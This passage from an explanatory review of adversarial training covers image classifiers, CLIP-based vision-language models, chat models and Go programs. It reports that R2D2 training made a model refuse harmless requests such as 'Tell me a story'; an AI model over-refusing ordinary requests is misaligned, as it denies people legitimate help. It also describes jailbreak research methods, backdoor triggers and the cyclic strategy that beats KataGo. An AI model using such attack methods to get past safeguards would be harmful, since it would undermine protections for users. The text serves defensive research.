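A TRADES update with ten attack steps takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary update. The most direct way to reduce this is to use fewer steps. On ImageNet, Singh and colleagues estimate that 50 epochs with two-step attacks take as much computation as 75 epochs with one step. This implies that each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary update, so two-step training takes about three times as much as ordinary training.

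The extra steps raised robust accuracy only slightly in their experiments. Going from one step to two increased the small ConvNeXt's robust accuracy from 46.4% to 47.5%. In longer runs, a third step added 0.7 points for that network and only 0.14 for the large one.

Older fast methods did worse. Wang, Mo and colleagues found that Fast-AT gave an ImageNet ResNet-50 26.24% robust accuracy and 55.62% clean accuracy, against 34.96% and 64.02% for standard adversarial training. The number of steps may not be the main cause of the gap, because Singh and colleagues list another ResNet-50 that reached 35.54% robust accuracy with one-step training.

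On CIFAR-10, where the budget is twice as large, RobustBench labels four networks as focused on fast adversarial training. Their robust accuracies range from 41.47% to 44.83%, about the same as the 44.04% of Mądry's 2018 network. The best of the four has the same architecture as the TRADES network, which reached 53.08% at a very slightly smaller budget. Backward smoothing, an efficient training method without this label, reached 51.12% with that architecture.

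One-step training can also fail suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* shows a run with a budget of 16/255 in which robustness to PGD collapsed at the ninth epoch.

Such a collapse can happen because a one-step attack checks only a single point. Suppose the loss rises as the attacker changes an image by up to 8 brightness levels, then falls back to its original value at 16. An attack that jumps straight to 16 leaves the loss unchanged, while PGD, moving 2 levels at a time, reaches the peak. Training can then lower the training loss by bending the loss surface this way, without making the network robust.

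The thesis traces the collapse to altered images that fail to mislead the network. Training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more such images. Penalising these images prevented the collapse in the thesis's experiments. Accuracy under the one-step attack remains high despite the collapse, but developers can detect it with little compute by testing the network with PGD during training.

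### What had improved by 2026

The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk most on CIFAR-10. The transformer that Wu and colleagues trained in 2025 is a single network, and it beats both mixed classifiers with 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 3.7 points below that of the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, AdvXL's clean accuracy of 83.9% is 7.1 points below that of the best ordinary model in VanillaBench, while the ten most robust models on the leaderboard trail by an average of 13.1 points. The results for Wu's transformer and AdvXL come from their developers' own tests. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench's leader still trails the best ordinary model by almost 21 points in clean accuracy.

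These improvements took more computation, even though AdvXL used one-step attacks for most of its training. Researchers can now prevent catastrophic overfitting, but one-step training alone has not come close to the CIFAR-10 record.

Robustness to other attacks has improved less clearly. Better architectures and training against several norms have raised l2 robustness considerably. But even the most l1-robust model in Singh's comparison, a large transformer without the convolutional stem, kept only 33.12% accuracy under l1 attacks.

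## Adversarial training beyond image classifiers

Image classification suits adversarial training unusually well. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to a fixed amount, PGD needs only a few gradient steps to find changes that cause errors, and comparing the prediction with the correct label shows whether the attack worked. Researchers have also tried adversarial training on vision-language models, language models and programs that play Go, where at least one of these conditions usually doesn't hold.

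Adversarial training carries over most directly to vision-language models, because they also take pixels as input. Many of them use CLIP's image network and pass its output to a language model. CLIP is a pair of networks trained to match images with captions. *Robust CLIP* (2024) adversarially trains only the image network, at budgets of 2/255 or 4/255. The attack changes an image to distort its embedding, which is the list of numbers the network produces for it, and training pulls the embedding back towards the original. Like the second term of TRADES, this needs no labels.

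Because the new embeddings stay close to the old ones, a developer can put the robust network into an existing model such as LLaVA without retraining the language model. In one demonstration in *Robust CLIP*, LLaVA then gave a good answer despite an attack. An earlier method, TeCoA, uses ImageNet's class labels instead, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that TeCoA tends to overfit. Both methods protect only against altered images, so an attacker can still change the text.

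### Why language models have no settled record

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Most attacks in this research are jailbreaks, which try to make the models comply anyway. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that robustness to jailbreaks is harder to define, achieve and measure than robustness on images.

A pixel budget makes sense for an image classifier because the right answer depends on the input. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog changes the correct label, so researchers require the altered image to stay close to the original. A chat model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the prompt, so there is no original input to stay close to. Researchers usually allow any prompt, and some also let the attacker retrain the model. Because nobody has agreed on a budget, language models have no counterpart to a figure like 73.71%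 at 8/255.

Attacks on text are also harder to optimise, because tokens are discrete. An attacker can't change one slightly, and gradients give only rough guidance about which token to try next. On images, automated attacks find worse failures than people do, but Rando and colleagues report that skilled people still outperform automated attacks on language models. A defence tested only with automated attacks may therefore look more robust than it is, as an image classifier does when tested with weak PGD.

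It is also hard to decide whether an attack worked. Researchers usually ask another language model to grade the answers, and some graders count anything other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A grader can also miss the same harmful answers as the defence. Suppose a defence filters answers with a model similar to the grader, and both miss the same 10 out of 100 harmful answers. The filter blocks the other 90, the grader marks the remaining 10 as harmless, and the reported attack success rate is 0% instead of 10%.

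Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that changing only the permitted length of a model's answers could change the measured success rates of attacks by up to 30%. They held this setting and others constant in a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, then tested 18 attacks on 33 models. None of the attacks worked on all the models, but every model was vulnerable to at least one of them.

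Even with a standard benchmark, companies often update their models without notice, so outsiders can't repeat earlier tests. In the 2026 version of their paper, Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but argue that worst-case robustness has barely improved. They recommend studying narrower problems to measure scientific progress. One possibility is to limit how much of a sentence the attacker can change, like a pixel budget for images.

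### Training on harmful prompts

HarmBench also introduced R2D2, which applies adversarial training to language models in the most literal way. An automated search rewrites a harmful prompt until the model becomes likely to comply, and training then teaches the model to refuse that prompt. The search takes about 20 minutes per prompt for a model with 7 billion weights, far too long to start afresh at every update. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 prompts and improves them gradually:

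1. It picks eight prompts at random and runs five steps of the search on each, against the current model.
2. It updates the model on the improved prompts and on ordinary conversations.
3. After every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool, so that the prompts stay varied.

The update minimises the sum of three losses:

$$L = -\log\big(1-p_\theta(\hat y \mid x)\big) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;+\; L_{\text{chat}}$$

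Here x is the attacked prompt, ŷ is the harmful answer the attacker wants, and y is a fixed refusal. The first term makes the harmful answer less likely, the second makes the refusal more likely, and the third preserves the model's ability to hold a normal conversation.

The run consisted of 500 updates, so it improved prompts 4,000 times. Starting each search from scratch would have taken about 1,300 chip-hours. The whole run took 128 chip-hours, or 16 hours on eight chips.

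Mazeika and colleagues used R2D2 to train Mistral 7B. The attack used in training then succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat, but both Llama models were more robust when averaged over all the attacks. R2D2 helped less against attacks that differed from the one used in training, just as l-infinity training on images often helps less against other types of attack. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, the R2D2 model scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat version.

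### Perturbing the input embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoid the slow search over tokens. A language model first converts each token to an embedding. Unlike tokens, embeddings can change by small amounts, so the attacker can use gradient steps as on images. The attack looks for the change δ that makes the harmful answer most likely:

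$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon}\; -\log p_\theta\big(\hat y \mid E(x)+\delta\big)$$

E(x) is the list of embeddings for the prompt, and δᵢ is the change to the i-th one. The budget ε is 5% to 10% of an average embedding's size, depending on the model. Training then makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely when the embeddings are changed this way.

The altered embeddings generally don't correspond to any real tokens, so a user couldn't type such an attack. The method works only if robustness to these artificial inputs carries over to real prompts.

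The researchers count 20 forward and backward passes for a ten-step attack and 2,570 for R2D2 to update one prompt. They estimate that their whole training run takes 299 times fewer passes than R2D2's. This estimate is less certain because it assumes R2D2 makes 2,000 updates, while HarmBench describes 500.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested two versions. CAT also trains on ordinary conversations, while CAPO uses a loss that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. They trained models with 2 to 7 billion weights and attacked them using 40 harmful requests from HarmBench. On models related to Mistral 7B, one attack succeeded on 16 requests (40%) after R2D2 and 4 (10%) after CAT. None of the main attacks succeeded against a Phi-3-mini model trained with CAPO, but with only 40 requests, an attack's true success rate could still be about 7%.

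Fine-tuning with CAPO but without attacks gave no robustness, so the gain came from the adversarial training. Training with one-step attacks worked about as well as training with ten-step ones, but reduced usefulness slightly more. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under an automated attack on real prompts. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four models, so this is weak evidence that one test can replace the other.

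Adversarial training can make a language model refuse harmless requests, and common tests can miss this. Researchers often test a model's knowledge without chat formatting but test its safety with it, so a model can score well on both tests and still be a poor assistant. With chat formatting, the R2D2 model refused many harmless requests, including "Tell me a story". Its refusals depended partly on phrasing, so it had learned to refuse a style of sentence as well as harmful content. CAT and CAPO produced far fewer refusals on 40 harmless requests written in that style.

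Stronger settings in CAPO also made models more robust but less useful, and at the extreme a model had high robustness and no usefulness. The TRADES weight has a similar effect, but usefulness is much harder to measure than clean accuracy on a fixed test set. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) still presents embedding attacks as a way to avoid the heavy computation of searching for prompts.

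### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training moves the attack further into the network, to the activations, which are the values its layers compute. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the network into an early part f and a later part g. The attacker changes the values passed between them:

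$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\hat y\big), \qquad \min_\theta L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^{*}),\,y\big)$$

The attacker looks for a change that minimises the loss for the harmful answer ŷ, and training then minimises the loss for the refusal y under that change. The attack changes four layers at once, each with its own budget, and only at the prompt's positions. The researchers expect deeper layers to represent more abstract features, so one change there might have the same effect as many differently worded prompts.

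The table compares the original Llama 3 8B with two fine-tuned versions, all tested with direct harmful requests and five kinds of attack. One version had only refusal training, which uses no attacks, and the other was also trained against attacks on its embeddings and activations. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | Average success rate, all six tests | Highest success rate | MMLU | Harmless requests answered |
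|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.6% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 100% |
| Refusal training | 6.0% | 14.3% | 63.9% | 100% |
| With attacks on embeddings and activations | 1.8% | 6.8% | 61.3% | 99.8% |

Refusal training accounts for most of the improvement, although one attack succeeded more often after it (14.3% of the time, up from 8.9%). Adding the attacks to training cut the remaining average success rate by more than two-thirds, but it lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points and took nine times as much computation. The Llama 3 test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from attacking the activations, because the final model was also trained on attacked embeddings.

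On Llama 2 7B, the combined method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network. It used only about 36 times fewer chip-hours, so counting passes overstates the practical saving.

The absolute success rates are uncertain. Sheshadri and colleagues checked some answers by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks their grader marked as successful had failed. Their manual tests also showed that people could still get harmful answers from the trained Llama 3 models.

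The same method can help remove backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. Ordinary adversarial training may never find the trigger, and the paper cites an earlier experiment in which such training strengthened a backdoor. Attacks on the activations can produce the hidden behaviour without the trigger, and training against these attacks made the behaviour easier to remove.

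The models in these training experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and had at most 8 billion weights. The success rates measured on them are weak evidence about the much larger models that companies run today, which often also have separate filters.

### When attackers and defenders both use more computation

An attack's success rate also depends on how much computation the attacker used. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues measured this mostly on text classifiers, where attack success can still be checked against a label. Their tasks included detecting spam and judging whether a film review was positive. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights and several Qwen2.5 models.

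Without adversarial training, larger models weren't reliably more robust. On film reviews, one attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was less robust than one with 124 million. HarmBench found no link between size and robustness within families of chat models. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures robustness by the computation an attacker needs, found that the benefit of size varied between types of attack.

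Adversarial training worked much more consistently. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 examples, added the altered versions to a pool, and trained on a mixture of pooled and unaltered examples. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and more training brought it below 5%. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike accuracy on unaltered images. Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds but used more computation overall, because each round required more of it.

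Models trained against a strong attack also resisted a weaker one. Larger models were better at resisting attacks that inserted text slightly earlier in the prompt than in training, but no model reliably resisted attacks that inserted it at the beginning.

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate on spam after different amounts of adversarial training. Their results follow roughly this pattern for a model of fixed size:

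$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{training}}^{\,s}, \qquad s<1$$

If s were 0.5, for example, four times as much training would only double the computation the attacker needs, so an attacker who also used four times as much computation would succeed more often than before. The values of s differed between models but were below 1 for every size tested, so the attacker gains when both sides increase their computation by the same factor.

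With larger models, the whole curve shifted in the defender's favour. If that trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more computation than defending it. This is an extrapolation from one task, and the researchers note that more efficient training, such as attacks on activations, might change the slope. The computation totals are also not directly comparable, because a defender trains a model once, while the attacker in these experiments has to run a new attack for every input.

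### Go programs far above human level

If a model makes mistakes under attack because its ability is limited, better models should eventually stop making them. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested programs that already play Go far better than people. Go avoids the difficulties of judging text, because the rules limit every move and decide who wins. It also shouldn't have a conflict like the one between clean and robust accuracy, since a perfect player would beat both ordinary opponents and adversaries.

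Researchers had previously trained an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. The adversary plays badly by normal standards and loses to human amateurs. It wins with a "cyclic" strategy, in which KataGo forms a ring of stones and does not detect that the adversary is about to capture the ring. People can easily learn to avoid this mistake.

Tseng and colleagues examined three defences:

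- KataGo's developer added hand-written positions based on the cyclic strategy to the program's training, in which it plays against itself. The games that started from them were at most a few tenths of a percent of the total.
- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest adversary.
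- They built a new program with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network.

They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The results depend on how much the program searches before each move, measured in visits to possible positions. The December 2023 version of KataGo plays above human level at about 64 visits or more.

| Defence | Strategy of the new adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
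|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | not cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | cyclic, last in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

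The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, the separately trained adversary almost never won once the program searched 4,096 positions, whereas the original adversary won 97% of games against undefended KataGo with the same amount of search. But the last adversary in the series still won 42% of games when the program searched 65,536 positions, so more search didn't remove the weakness. Training that last adversary took only 26% as much computation as training the program it attacked, and training the separate one took less than 5%.

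Each defence based on adversarial training worked well against the adversaries it had trained on. After nine rounds of training, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to earlier adversaries when it searched enough. The new cyclic strategies differed from the old ones in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but KataGo's training didn't carry over from one to the next.

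On CIFAR-10, by contrast, ordinary adversarially trained networks have kept nearly all their measured robustness under later attacks, probably because training covers the possible attacks better than it does in Go. PGD quickly finds a damaging change to each image, so a network trains on millions of these changes, all within a small, fixed size limit. In Go, the adversary has to learn a whole strategy, and nine rounds produced only nine closely related ones.

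In those nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks, possibly by perturbing activations, as in language models. They also suggest training each program against a population of different opponents, since one that plays only itself may never encounter the strategies that beat it.
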